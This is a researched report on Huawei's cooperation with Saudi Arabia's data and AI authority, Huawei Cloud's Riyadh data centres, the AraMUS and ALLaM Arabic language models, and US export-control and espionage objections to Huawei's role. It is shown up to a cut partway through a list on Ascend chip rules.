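# Huawei Cloud and Saudi Arabia's SDAIA: cooperation on Arabic language models

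## What have SDAIA and Huawei agreed to do together?

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the government body in charge of data and AI policy in Saudi Arabia. It has announced two agreements with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips. The first, from October 2020, covers training, Arabic-language AI and a possible AI platform. The second, from September 2024, covers training and publicity. Over the same years, Huawei Cloud, the Huawei business that rents out computing, storage and AI services, opened data centres in Riyadh and obtained Saudi permission to handle government data. Huawei Cloud also says the Saudi government built an Arabic language model on its services. The United States has objected to Huawei's role in Saudi AI. Most public information about the two agreements comes from press releases.

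The Saudi government set up SDAIA in 2019, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as board chairman. AIwire's *NCAI and Huawei Announce MOU to Develop Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities* (2020), a reprint of SDAIA's release, lists three arms. The National Data Management Office writes the rules on data. The National Information Center runs the government's data infrastructure and internal cloud. The National Center for AI (NCAI) carries out the national AI strategy, and it later built ALLaM, SDAIA's family of Arabic and English language models.

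A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, usually by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word and adjusting after each error. With enough text and computing power, it can answer questions, translate or summarise. Arabic is difficult for these models because there is less Arabic text online than the number of speakers would suggest, writers normally leave out the short vowels (so one spelling can stand for several words), and the spoken dialects differ a good deal from the formal written language. Majid Altuwaijri, who then headed the NCAI, called Arabic "really under-served when it comes to AI technologies" in an interview in China Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Huawei sign deal to develop Arabic-specific AI* (2020).

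Both SDAIA agreements with Huawei are memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do together. Such a memorandum usually has no price, delivery date or penalty, and either side can let it lapse. Any later payments or obligations are set out in separate contracts. The wording also tends to be loose. When Huawei signed a memorandum with the Saudi survey authority in September 2024 about a mapping tool called KSA MapGPT, the two sides agreed to "explore avenues for cooperation" in developing it, according to Zawya's *GEOSA, Huawei sign deal to develop Saudi MapGPT*. Neither SDAIA nor Huawei appears to have published the full text of their memoranda, so the terms below are as announced.

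### October 2020: training and Arabic recognition

SDAIA held its first Global AI Summit online on 21 and 22 October 2020. On the second day, Altuwaijri and Charles Yang, president of Huawei Middle East, announced the memorandum between the NCAI and Huawei. Some outlets named SDAIA as the Saudi party and others named the NCAI, which is part of SDAIA.

According to AIwire, Huawei "will support" the NCAI in training Saudi AI engineers and students and in addressing "Arabic language AI-related capabilities". The other plans are worded more tentatively. The two sides would "explore" an AI Capability Platform to adapt technology to local needs, and a national talent programme to give university students, researchers and developers professional training in AI tools. They also aimed to create a joint strategy for developing AI skills.

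The term Arabic-language capabilities seems to have meant mostly speech and character recognition, which turn sound or images into text, rather than a general model that writes Arabic. *Saudi Arabia signs MoUs with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei on AI* (Arab News, 2020) reported that SDAIA's Twitter account described the purpose as recognising the Arabic language and its characters, with researchers from both sides. Altuwaijri told China Daily that work had already begun on both spoken and written Arabic. ChatGPT was still two years away. The term is loose enough to have covered later language-model work, but nobody announced such work in 2020.

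Huawei also had a commercial interest. Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia partners with Huawei in AI capability development* (2020) relayed a Huawei statement that described the capability programme as a way for governments, enterprises and research institutes in the kingdom to find "suitable technology partners", of which Huawei is one. China Daily added that the agreement dealt with how the kingdom could benefit from Huawei hardware, without naming any product.

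These accounts don't include a sum of money or the number of people Huawei will train. The 20,000 people mentioned in several articles are a national target, not Huawei's. MEED lists 20,000 AI and data specialists by 2030 among the goals of the Saudi AI strategy launched at the same summit, along with $20 billion of investment and at least 300 start-ups.

SDAIA also signed agreements with IBM and Alibaba Cloud that day, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia signs strategic MoUs with three technology giants on AI* (2020) presented the three together. IBM was to develop uses of AI in health and energy and provide training. Alibaba Cloud was to work on smart cities, with a more concrete plan than Huawei's. Altuwaijri said the work would start in Riyadh and use Alibaba's "City Brain", a system for managing city services. Facial recognition would need extra training data, Altuwaijri said, because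 men in the population wear headdresses and many women cover their faces. Huawei was the partner for Arabic in 2020, but both it and IBM were to provide training.

### 2022 and 2023: agreements with other parts of the state

There is no public record of an agreement between SDAIA and Huawei from 2022 or 2023. The obvious occasion for one was SDAIA's second summit, in September 2022. Saudi Gazette's *AI Global Summit concludes in Riyadh with over 10,000 participants* (2022) names SDAIA deals with IBM, Halliburton, Google Cloud and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but none with Huawei. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia's Global AI Summit*, a consultancy's account of the summit, doesn't mention Huawei either. These accounts don't rule out a deal, because participants signed more than 40 agreements and neither account lists them all. SDAIA signed four more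 memoranda at the LEAP technology fair in Riyadh in February 2023. Zawya's *Saudi SDAIA signs agreements, launches companies gate to increase beneficiary satisfaction* (2023) lists the partners as Mobile Bay Company, the Artificial Intelligence Training Center, the Saudi telecoms company stc and the Arab Open University.

Huawei did sign with the Saudi state in this period, through the communications ministry. During Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit in December 2022, deputy minister Bassam Al-Bassam and Eric Yang, chief executive of Huawei Saudi Arabia, signed a memorandum whose terms are in Zawya's *Saudi's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology inks MoU with Huawei*. SDAIA was not among the named parties. The terms cover networks, start-ups, scholarships and cloud computing:

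- Huawei would help the ministry prepare the business case and regulations for very fast broadband, with a pilot district in 2023.
- The two would work on a common network standard for all government bodies.
- Huawei would support start-ups working on AI, smart cities and other fields, and would set up scholarships for university students.
- The ministry pledged to support Huawei in building a cloud region in the kingdom.

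Reuters described the same memorandum in grander terms. El Yaakoubi and Ehab, relying on a statement from the government communication office, reported in *Saudi Arabia signs MoU with China's Huawei* that it covers cloud computing and "high-tech complexes" in Saudi cities. They did not mention language models. Of the memorandum's terms, the pledge on the cloud region probably mattered most for Huawei's later AI business in the kingdom.

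### September 2024: training again

Huawei's second memorandum with SDAIA came at the authority's third summit, in Riyadh. Cheng (2024) reports in *Saudi Arabia, Huawei sign MOU to train, develop talent* that Ahmed Awad Al-Ghamdi, head of SDAIA's capacity-building sector, and Ziad Al-Rashid, a Huawei vice-president, signed it on 11 September 2024. The parties agreed to train Saudi AI specialists and technical staff, and to run a joint campaign introducing AI to the public through publications, social media and events. SDAIA's own summary, in PR Newswire's *Global Dialogue on AI-Led Innovation, Governance, and Impact on Humanity Continues* (2024), matches this. Neither account gives a budget, a number of trainees or a timetable, or mentions the Arabic-language work of 2020.

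That absence would mean little if SDAIA had simply not been discussing language models that week. But it had. The day before, it signed a memorandum with NAVER, the South Korean internet company, to design an advanced Arabic language model, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi SDAIA Signs MoU with NAVER LABS and NAVER CLOUD* reported. A memorandum with Microsoft also focused mainly on Arabic language models, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *SDAIA, Microsoft join hands to drive innovation in genAI*. IBM's concerned a possible AI centre of excellence, in the account of OGN News' *SDAIA signs MoU with IBM for AI Centre of Excellence* (2024). The officials who signed for SDAIA came from different parts of the authority:

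| Partner | Signatory for SDAIA | Announced subject | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAVER | Esam Alwagait, director of the National Information Center | An Arabic language model; data-centre and cloud services | Asharq Al-Awsat |
| Microsoft | Yaser Alonaizan, chief executive of the NCAI | Generative AI, mainly Arabic language models; training | Sharikat Mubasher |
| IBM | Yaser Alonaizan, chief executive of the NCAI | A possible AI centre of excellence | OGN News |
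| Huawei | Ahmed Awad Al-Ghamdi, head of capacity building | Training; a publicity campaign | Cheng |

In 2020 the head of the NCAI announced the Huawei agreement himself. By 2024 the centre was signing with two American companies, and Huawei's counterpart was the training department. This change supports only limited conclusions, because participants signed over 80 agreements and memoranda at the summit, according to PR Newswire's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action* (2024), and the NAVER and Microsoft texts were presumably no more binding than Huawei's. Huawei was also still welcome at the summit. Huawei Cloud was a sponsor, according to Makkah Newspaper's *Huawei Cloud demonstrating AI for Industries Strategy to Solve Real-world problems* (2024). Still, on the announced terms, SDAIA was looking to other companies for help with Arabic models.

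### The Riyadh cloud region and what it may do

Huawei's cloud business in Saudi Arabia is separate from the memoranda and more concrete, because it involves physical data centres, a licence and a purchasing agreement. The main Saudi bodies involved were the communications ministry, the telecoms regulator, the National Cybersecurity Authority and the spending authority. SDAIA had no announced part in any of the steps.

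Huawei Cloud (2023) announced in February 2023 that it would open a cloud region in Saudi Arabia, a group of data centres in one area from which it serves customers, and invest $400 million over five years. The Riyadh region opened on 4 September 2023. It has three "availability zones", separate sites that keep running if another fails. In PR Newswire's *"With Saudi, Go Global" Huawei Cloud Launches Services in Saudi Arabia* (2023), Huawei promised 68 services and local data storage. The services on offer included Pangu 3.0, Huawei's family of large AI models. A Huawei official told a briefing that the centre would support government services and allow for language models in Arabic, according to Al-Monitor's *China's Huawei opens cloud data center in Riyadh to grow MENA footprint* (2023). The official was describing what customers could do there and did not announce a model.

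Two Saudi rules help explain why Huawei built locally. The government had said it would stop signing contracts after 2023 with foreign companies that had no regional headquarters in the kingdom, and Huawei opened one in Riyadh that year, as Kirton and Mo of Reuters reported. Government data must also stay in the country, with only narrow legal exceptions, according to *Saudi Arabia Cloud Compliance* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. A provider without Saudi data centres could therefore barely compete for government work.

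Later in 2023 Huawei Cloud obtained a Class C licence, the highest available, from the Saudi regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST). According to CST's *Registered Cloud Computing Services Providers*, Class A providers may handle only public government data, Class B adds confidential data, and Class C adds secret and top-secret data. The National Cybersecurity Authority first assessed Huawei Cloud against two sets of security controls, the company said in Zawya's *Huawei Cloud advances cloud operations in the Kingdom with new license*. The licence suggests how far Saudi officials were prepared to trust a Chinese supplier. It allows agencies to put top-secret files on Huawei's servers, but whether any agency has done so is not public.

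In the last step, Huawei Cloud joined the framework agreement for cloud services run by the Expenditure and Projects Efficiency Authority (EXPRO), which oversees government spending. Under such an agreement, the state settles suppliers, specifications and prices in advance, so each agency can order directly instead of running its own tender. EXPRO's *"Expenditure Efficiency Forum" Concludes Its Activities* (2024) describes a range of local and foreign suppliers, standard prices and multi-year contracts, with all orders going through Etimad, the government's online marketplace. The company's statement in Zawya (2025) dates its entry to December 2024, but MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Cloud Enters Saudi Arabia's Government Cloud Framework to Support Digital Transformation* (2025) places the announcement at EXPRO's forum in November. Huawei's part covers infrastructure (rented servers and storage)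 and platforms (tools for building software on them).

Huawei was not the only company to win a place in the framework. The Saudi firm Edarat had won a one-year place on 30 October 2024, according to Argaam's *Edarat wins one-year deal cloud services from EXPRO* (2024). A place in the framework does not guarantee sales. Huawei told Zawya in 2025 that its Riyadh region served over 1,000 customers "across critical sectors", but did not say how many were government bodies or whether SDAIA was one of them.

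### Evidence that the agreements were carried out

There is very little public evidence of what the 2020 memorandum produced. Neither side seems to have published the number of engineers and students Huawei trained, and there is no record of the AI Capability Platform launching. In September 2022 the NCAI launched "Your Voice", a system that turns Arabic speech into text, which is close to what the 2020 announcements had described. Saudi Gazette named the partner as a Saudi AI company wholly owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Huawei researchers may have contributed earlier, but there is no public record of it.

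Huawei publishes training figures for Saudi Arabia as a whole. At the opening of the Riyadh region, it said it had "cultivated" 10,000 people with IT skills and promised to train 200,000 developers within five years, build products with 1,000 local partners and help 2,000 start-ups (PR Newswire carried the full list). The 10,000 can't be treated as a result of the SDAIA agreement, because Huawei has operated in the kingdom since 2002 and trains people with several other bodies. One is the Saudi Digital Academy, with which it set a target of 8,000 trainees in a 2022 memorandum, according to Zawya's *Saudi Digital Academy and Huawei to cooperate in nurturing future digital talent*. Huawei has not said how many of the 10,000 studied AI or came through SDAIA. No figures for the 2024 memorandum are public.

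Huawei has also kept signing agreements with other Saudi institutions. In June 2026 it reached an agreement on AI and smart cities with the technology arm of the state-owned National Housing Company (Arab News, *Saudi NHC Innovation signs AI, smart-city partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance*, 2026). In September 2026 it signed a memorandum with Prince Sattam bin Abdulaziz University to train people in cloud computing, big data, AI and networks (Alshammari, *New partnership will equip Saudi talent with future-ready tech skills*, 2026). Huawei had offered SDAIA much of this two years earlier.

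## Did Huawei help build Saudi Arabia's Arabic language models?

Huawei worked with a Saudi state-owned company to build one Arabic language model, AraMUS, which was published in 2023. No public evidence shows that it helped build ALLaM, SDAIA's family of models, and the technical record suggests that an in-house team built them on Nvidia hardware. But Huawei Cloud says the Saudi government used its services to develop an Arabic model. It did not name the model, so the claim could be true if it refers to a model other than ALLaM, or if Huawei Cloud played a smaller role in ALLaM than training it.

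### Huawei Cloud's claims in September 2024

Huawei Cloud held a customer summit in Riyadh on 2 September 2024, a year after its data centres there opened. In a press release the next day, Huawei Cloud (2024) said that the Saudi government had "developed its own Arabic LLM", or large language model, by using Huawei Cloud, and added that the model supported over 20 AI applications "with high resource utilization". The claim is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about other government work: a platform for sharing data between departments, and a version of Huawei's Pangu model for managing cities.

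Jacqueline Shi, president of marketing and sales at Huawei Cloud, told journalists at the summit that Huawei had "deployed the first commercial Arabic large language model in the Saudi market", according to Gulf Business' *Huawei Cloud commits to accelerate realisation of Saudi Vision 2030*. The press release describes the government as the developer and Huawei as the service provider, but Shi's statement doesn't mention the government. The two accounts could describe the same model or two separate ones.

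Neither statement names the model, the agency or the chips. Shi had just mentioned Huawei's Ascend cloud services, which run on its own Ascend AI chips, but did not say the Arabic model used them. Huawei also did not give the model's size, training date or test scores.

No Saudi official seems to have publicly confirmed either claim. Huawei Cloud's (2024) agenda for the summit lists Khaled Alhazmi, who ran the Digital Government Authority's government cloud office, as a speaker, but nobody from SDAIA. The following week Huawei Cloud sponsored SDAIA's own AI summit. Its press release from that event, carried by the news site Al Bawaba, promotes Pangu models for weather, city management, mining and self-driving cars, but no Arabic model. The omission would be odd if Huawei had just helped SDAIA build the national language model, though a government customer may have asked for discretion.

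### AraMUS, the model Huawei did help build

The one clear case of joint work is *AraMUS* (Alghamdi, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a research paper that presented what was then the largest Arabic language model with published test results. Of the twelve authors, seven worked for Huawei Cloud, three for other parts of Huawei and two for Tonomus, the technology company of NEOM, a Saudi development project owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Asaad Alghamdi of Tonomus and Xinyu Duan of Huawei Cloud share first authorship. None of the twelve worked for SDAIA, so there is no sign that AraMUS came out of SDAIA's 2020 memorandum with Huawei.

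AraMUS has 11 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder reads the whole input and turns each piece into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the decoder uses those numbers to write the output one piece at a time. Most chatbots, including ALLaM, have only a decoder, which treats the question and the answer as one text to continue. The team trained AraMUS by hiding about 15% of the text and having the model fill it in. They chose this design, which follows Google's T5, because earlier work had found that it did well at both classifying and writing text.

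Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team took 8.7 terabytes of Arabic from 90 monthly collections from 2013 to 2022 and discarded 95% of it as noise or duplicates. It then added news, books, Wikipedia and 47 gigabytes of dialect text. In all, the team reduced 8.8 terabytes of text to 529 gigabytes.

Huawei's cloud researchers trained AraMUS for two months on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, in 16 servers of eight, although Huawei sells a competing chip. The appendix gives some detail on the servers, batch sizes and learning rate, but not the servers' location or owner, so the training could have taken place in Saudi Arabia, China or elsewhere.

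The paper also contains no download link or plan for a release, even though Alghamdi and colleagues complained that outsiders could not test two rival Arabic models, NOOR and Jasmine. Huawei has been more open with its smaller models. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2024) published the code and models for a new version of JABER in *On the importance of Data Scale in Pretraining Arabic Language Models*. Huawei researchers had built the original JABER and the 369-million-parameter SABER before AraMUS.

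The main test for AraMUS, SABER and JABER was ALUE, a set of eight Arabic tasks such as telling dialects apart or spotting offensive language. AraMUS averaged 79.8 on the hidden test questions, SABER 77.3 and JABER 73.7. AraMUS scored 2.5 points higher than SABER but was 30 times its size. The gap was much wider on a separate set of questions about difficult features of Arabic, where AraMUS scored 42.0 and SABER 26.2. AraMUS still led the ALUE table on 1 January 2024, according to Ghaddar and colleagues. ALUE didn't measure what people now expect of a language model, such as holding a conversation or following instructions. The team adapted AraMUS to each task separately before testing it.

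AraMUS shows that Huawei had the staff and experience to build a large Arabic model with a Saudi partner by mid-2023, but it offers little evidence about whether SDAIA used them.

### How SDAIA built ALLaM

SDAIA instead built three of the four models described in *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) from Llama 2, a family of mainly English models that the American company Meta had released for others to download and modify. SDAIA therefore didn't have to pay to teach those three models English, reasoning and general knowledge from scratch.

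The team first expanded Llama 2's vocabulary, the fixed list of words and pieces of words, called tokens, that a language model uses to read text. The list had so few Arabic entries that Arabic words were often broken into single letters, or even into the bytes that computers use to store them. This slowed training, increased the computation needed to generate answers and reduced the amount of Arabic the model could take in at once. The team built a separate Arabic list and added every token that Llama 2 lacked to the model's vocabulary.

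Llama 2 had no learned values for the new tokens, though. The team started each one at the average of the values Llama 2 had already learned for the pieces it would have split that token into. The model then learned Arabic much faster than it did from random starting values.

The team then trained the models further on 1.2 trillion tokens (600 billion for the largest model), 45% Arabic and 55% English. They included English to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. They also kept the learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the model, at the low level where Llama 2's training had ended, because other settings usually damaged the model's English.

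Even as a government agency, SDAIA struggled to find enough Arabic text. It gathered 270 billion tokens from websites, news, books and transcripts, then doubled the total by machine-translating English text into Arabic with its own system. The translations helped the model connect the two languages and reduced how much it forgot of its earlier training.

The team trained the fourth model, which has 7 billion parameters, from scratch instead of starting with Llama 2's weights (the learned values of its parameters). They used 4 trillion tokens of English first, then the same mix of Arabic and English. Small experiments had suggested that training on both languages from the start could slow the learning of each.

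These steps produce a model that continues text. To make it answer questions, the team trained it on millions of sample instructions and responses, then on pairs of better and worse answers in which people had checked the better one. The largest ALLaM scored 75.9 on a set of Arabic exam questions, while the chat version of Llama 2 at the same size scored 40.8. These scores, like those for AraMUS, are now out of date.

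Bari and colleagues report that they had between 128 and 1,024 A100 chips at different times and used about 5 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). They refer to "our GPU cluster" without saying where it was, and they name no cloud company in their account of the training. The only affiliation on the paper is the NCAI, the SDAIA centre that signed the 2020 memorandum with Huawei. An appendix lists each person's work, including that of the colleague who led the computing infrastructure and the two who trained the earliest version with NeMo, Nvidia's software for building language models. The paper's closest reference to Huawei is a citation of AraMUS in a list of earlier Arabic models.

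SDAIA's documentation for the released models is consistent with this. *ALLaM-1-13b-instruct*, SDAIA's model card for the version on IBM's platform, names the NCAI as the developer and Nvidia's Megatron-LM as the basis of the training code. AraMUS also used Megatron-LM, but so did many other projects, so the overlap isn't evidence of a link.

### How the two projects compare

| | AraMUS | ALLaM |
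| --- | --- | --- |
| Builders | Huawei and Tonomus | NCAI, part of SDAIA |
| Published | 2023 | 2024 |
| Design | Encoder-decoder | Decoder only |
| Largest version | 11 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Starting point | From scratch | Llama 2 for three models; one from scratch |
| Arabic training text | 529 gigabytes | 540 billion tokens, half of them machine-translated |
| Nvidia A100 chips | 128 | 128 to 1,024 |
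| GPU-hours | About 184,000 | About 5 million |
| Public access | None announced | IBM, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others |

Multiplying 128 chips by 24 hours by 60 days gives 184,320 GPU-hours for AraMUS, roughly one twenty-seventh of ALLaM's 5 million.

The ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because the AraMUS number covers one training run and the ALLaM number seems to cover the whole project. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For ALLaM's four final models, this comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations. Bari and colleagues measured 135 to 167 trillion operations per second on each chip, so the final runs should have needed only 1.0 to 1.3 million GPU-hours. Earlier versions, experiments and failed runs may account for much of the rest. By the same estimate, the 13-billion-parameter ALLaM needed about 170,000 GPU-hours,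 close to the AraMUS total, not counting the computing Meta had used to train Llama 2.

Even so, 5 million GPU-hours is a lot of computing, about 200 days with all 1,024 chips running day and night. If Huawei had hosted it, the job would have been far larger than AraMUS, and one would expect more than a sentence about it in a press release.

### Did SDAIA train ALLaM on Huawei's cloud?

Huawei probably did not help build Saudi Arabia's Arabic language models, because SDAIA had a suitable machine of its own. In September 2024, ten days after Huawei's summit, SDAIA (2024) announced plans with Nvidia to expand its "existing NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD infrastructure" to more than 5,000 chips. A SuperPOD is a supercomputer that Nvidia designs as a package of servers, networking and software. The existing system was in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Saudi Arabia and Nvidia plan a 5,000-GPU platform* (2024).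 In the same announcement, SDAIA said that developers would use Nvidia's NeMo software to build applications with ALLaM.

This fits well with a paper about "our" cluster of Nvidia chips, but the evidence is circumstantial. SDAIA didn't say outright that it had trained ALLaM on the SuperPOD, and it didn't say when the machine started work or how many chips it had. People also say "our cluster" about machines they rent. The Nvidia chips alone don't rule Huawei out, since Huawei's researchers used the same type for AraMUS.

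A smaller role for Huawei is harder to rule out. Collecting and filtering web pages, translating billions of words and storing the results all take ordinary computing, which SDAIA could have rented from any cloud provider. Huawei also sells Huawei Cloud Stack, a version of its cloud software that customers run in their own data centres, so "using Huawei Cloud" does not necessarily mean using Huawei's servers. Research papers seldom list every supplier. If Huawei's involvement was of this kind, its sentence would be technically true but misleading about who did the work.

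### Did Huawei host the finished model?

Running a finished model for users is separate from training it, and SDAIA has let foreign companies run ALLaM. IBM (2024) announced on 21 May 2024 that ALLaM was available on watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. Microsoft lists a 7-billion-parameter version in its model catalogue. Bridgemena's *Saudi’s ALLaM Model Steps onto the Global Stage via Hugging Face* adds Qualcomm's AI cloud in 2025 and then Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but doesn't list Huawei. The Hugging Face copy is now under the account of HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

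However, those services are all open to outside customers. A ministry running ALLaM privately on Huawei's servers in Riyadh would not appear on such a list, and Huawei's licence there allowed it to handle even top-secret government data. The mention of 20 applications also fits hosting better than training, since applications run on a finished model.

The word "developed" is hard to explain if a customer only ran a model on Huawei Cloud. An agency might have used its own documents to adapt ALLaM on Huawei's servers, which marketing staff could plausibly describe as developing a model. That would reconcile the press release with the ALLaM paper, but there is no direct evidence for it.

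### Did Huawei mean another model?

Shi's claim about the "first commercial" Arabic model was most likely about Huawei's own product. Huawei launched an Arabic version of Pangu in Cairo, together with its first public cloud in Egypt. CDO Magazine (2024) dates the launch to May 2024. The model has 100 billion parameters and also recognises Arabic speech, with 96% accuracy according to Huawei. Middle East AI News' *Huawei reveals 100B Arabic LLM* described it as the first specialised Arabic model from a global technology vendor, which is close to Shi's wording. Shi also listed Pangu among Huawei's products just before making the claim.

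The claim that it was first in Saudi Arabia is doubtful. IBM began offering ALLaM to business customers in the same month, and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had released its Arabic model Jais the previous August. Huawei could still be first under some definitions of "commercial" and "deployed", but Shi gave no customer or date that would allow the claim to be checked.

Pangu might also explain the claim about the government's model. Huawei offered it partly as a base that customers could turn into their own models by adding local dialects or specialist knowledge. An agency that did this on Huawei's cloud would have "its own Arabic LLM", as the press release put it. However, Huawei announced the service from Cairo, and Middle East AI News expected the first users to be in Egypt and North Africa. Saudi government data also generally has to stay in the kingdom, so Huawei would have had to run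 the model in Riyadh or install it in the agency's own data centre, either of which it could do.

AraMUS is a weaker candidate. Alghamdi and colleagues presented it as a research model, and there is no public record of any application using it, let alone 20. It might still have been loosely called the Saudi government's model, because Tonomus belongs to a state-owned project and seven of the paper's authors worked for Huawei Cloud.

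Shi was probably talking about Pangu, but the government's model remains unidentified. It could be a customised Pangu or a private copy of ALLaM, since either would fit the press release. Huawei would have supplied the model itself if it was Pangu, but would only have rented out computers if it was ALLaM, which SDAIA built from Meta's weights on Nvidia's chips.

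## Why did the United States object to Huawei's role?

US officials worried that Huawei's equipment in the Gulf would let China spy on customers, that American AI chips and know-how would leak to China, and that Huawei would win customers for Chinese chips in place of American ones. These worries were mostly about Huawei or the Gulf in general. SDAIA was mentioned by name only in connection with chips, when Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it was talking to Huawei about buying some. No US official seems to have publicly criticised SDAIA's 2020 or 2024 memorandum with Huawei.

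### Espionage through Huawei equipment

US officials allege that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its devices leave customers open to Chinese espionage. Huawei has long denied both claims, Lim (2024) noted in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*. For years the dispute was about telecoms networks, and several US allies promised to remove Huawei equipment from theirs. By 2024 the dispute had spread to AI and the Middle East. That June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said the United States wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence.

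Chhabra was discussing the United Arab Emirates, but the same reasoning would apply to Saudi Arabia. It is more relevant to Huawei Cloud's Riyadh data centres, which may hold top-secret government files, than to SDAIA's agreements about training. US agencies have not published any evidence of Huawei spying on Saudi customers.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, took the best-known American measure against Huawei by putting it on the Entity List, often called a blacklist. Anyone who wants to send a listed company goods or technology covered by these controls needs a licence, and BIS said it would normally refuse one for Huawei. To justify the listing, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gave the example of an indictment accusing Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran, not of espionage.

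The listing restricts what others may supply to Huawei, but it did not prohibit SDAIA from signing agreements with the company or renting its servers. BIS also listed 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 countries and territories, including Egypt, Oman and Qatar, but none in Saudi Arabia.

### Leakage of American chips and know-how

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to look for them elsewhere. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it also needed licences to sell some A100 and H100 chips to "some countries in the Middle East", according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* (2023). SDAIA used A100 chips for ALLaM. Nvidia did not name the countries or say why the licences were required.

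BIS set out a general rule that October in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule took effect on 17 November and extended the licence requirement to three groups of countries. The countries included Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the law firm Kelley Drye described the added countries as posing a heightened risk of diversion to China.

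The rule required export licenses but did not ban sales. BIS would presume approval for sales to a Saudi buyer, but not to a company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the chips were going to Riyadh. A Saudi agency could therefore expect approval in principle, but each application allowed Washington to ask about the buyer's Chinese partners and set conditions.

The historian Christopher Miller said in DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023) that Huawei's presence was part of the reason for the concern. He thought officials mainly feared that Chinese firms would use the Middle East to get chips they could not buy directly. This fear had some basis, since a 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, had found that the Chinese military got most of its AI chips through intermediaries.

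Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute doubted that Washington expected the Saudis or Emiratis to hand over chips deliberately, since both depend on the United States. He thought it was more likely worried about espionage, reverse-engineering and accidental transfer. The analyst Martin Chorzempa later told DW that China might also benefit by sending people to work in the region and learn, without obtaining any chips. Controls on hardware shipments would do little to prevent that.

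The most serious public allegation that technology leaked to Huawei involves a UAE company. US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from Abu Dhabi's G42 had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report cited in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The technology included software for optimising the missiles' flight. The sources were anonymous, and it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use. The account does not mention diverted American chips or SDAIA.

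In Saudi Arabia, the clearest signs of worry came from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (2023) reported in *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* that people there feared the university's Chinese ties would prevent it from getting the Nvidia chips for a new supercomputer, Shaheen III. A KAUST professor had just launched AceGPT, an Arabic language model, with two research institutions in Shenzhen, and Chinese researchers made up 34% of the university's postdoctoral staff.

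KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's project and had not run on its existing supercomputer. It said it complied with US export rules, and that only its own administrators and the American supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, would have physical and system-level access to the new machine. Kerr and colleagues reported no leak, and Huawei was not involved in AceGPT. The staff worried about how Washington might react.

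Edward Byrne, named KAUST's president in 2024, signalled that the university would give up Chinese ties if they endangered its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. The head of Alat, a Saudi state-backed investment company, had said in May that the company would divest from China if the United States asked.

### What G42 gave up

G42 had already chosen between American and Chinese technology. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and Huawei had supplied servers and other equipment for its data centres. Fortune (2023) cited a November 2023 New York Times report that Biden administration officials had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. In December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the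 Financial Times, as quoted by Fortune. He also gave a commercial reason, saying the Chinese companies were not the leaders in AI.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post, the deal came with a binding security framework that the companies had developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Chhabra called the deal a "positive development" because Microsoft was an alternative to Huawei.

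The chips took longer. The first big US approval for the UAE, in October 2025, reportedly excluded G42, which got its own approval the next month. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department did not let G42 receive AI chips without a licence until July 2026. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that G42 still had nine months to become an American company, and critics feared it could rent its computing power to China.

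The comparison between SDAIA and G42 is imperfect. SDAIA's known supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, so it may have had little Huawei equipment to remove. The Saudi state as a whole had more at stake because of Huawei's cloud region in Riyadh. G42's promise did not resolve the issue for the whole UAE either. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged American officials to ask what the UAE government was doing about its other technology companies.

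### Customers for Chinese AI chips

Officials in Washington also wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology. Developers have to adapt software to the chips they use, so a customer that starts with Huawei's Ascend chips may find it hard to switch later. This objection does not depend on whether Huawei spies or whether Nvidia chips reach China.

BIS issued a warning about the Ascend chips themselves on 13 May 2025. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the 910B, 910C and 910D. The legal argument runs as follows:

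1. US export law covers some foreign-made goods if American technology, software or machinery went into making them. BIS thinks this is likely for the Ascend chips.
2. Someone therefore probably needed a US licence to design or produce them. Without one, the work probably broke the law.
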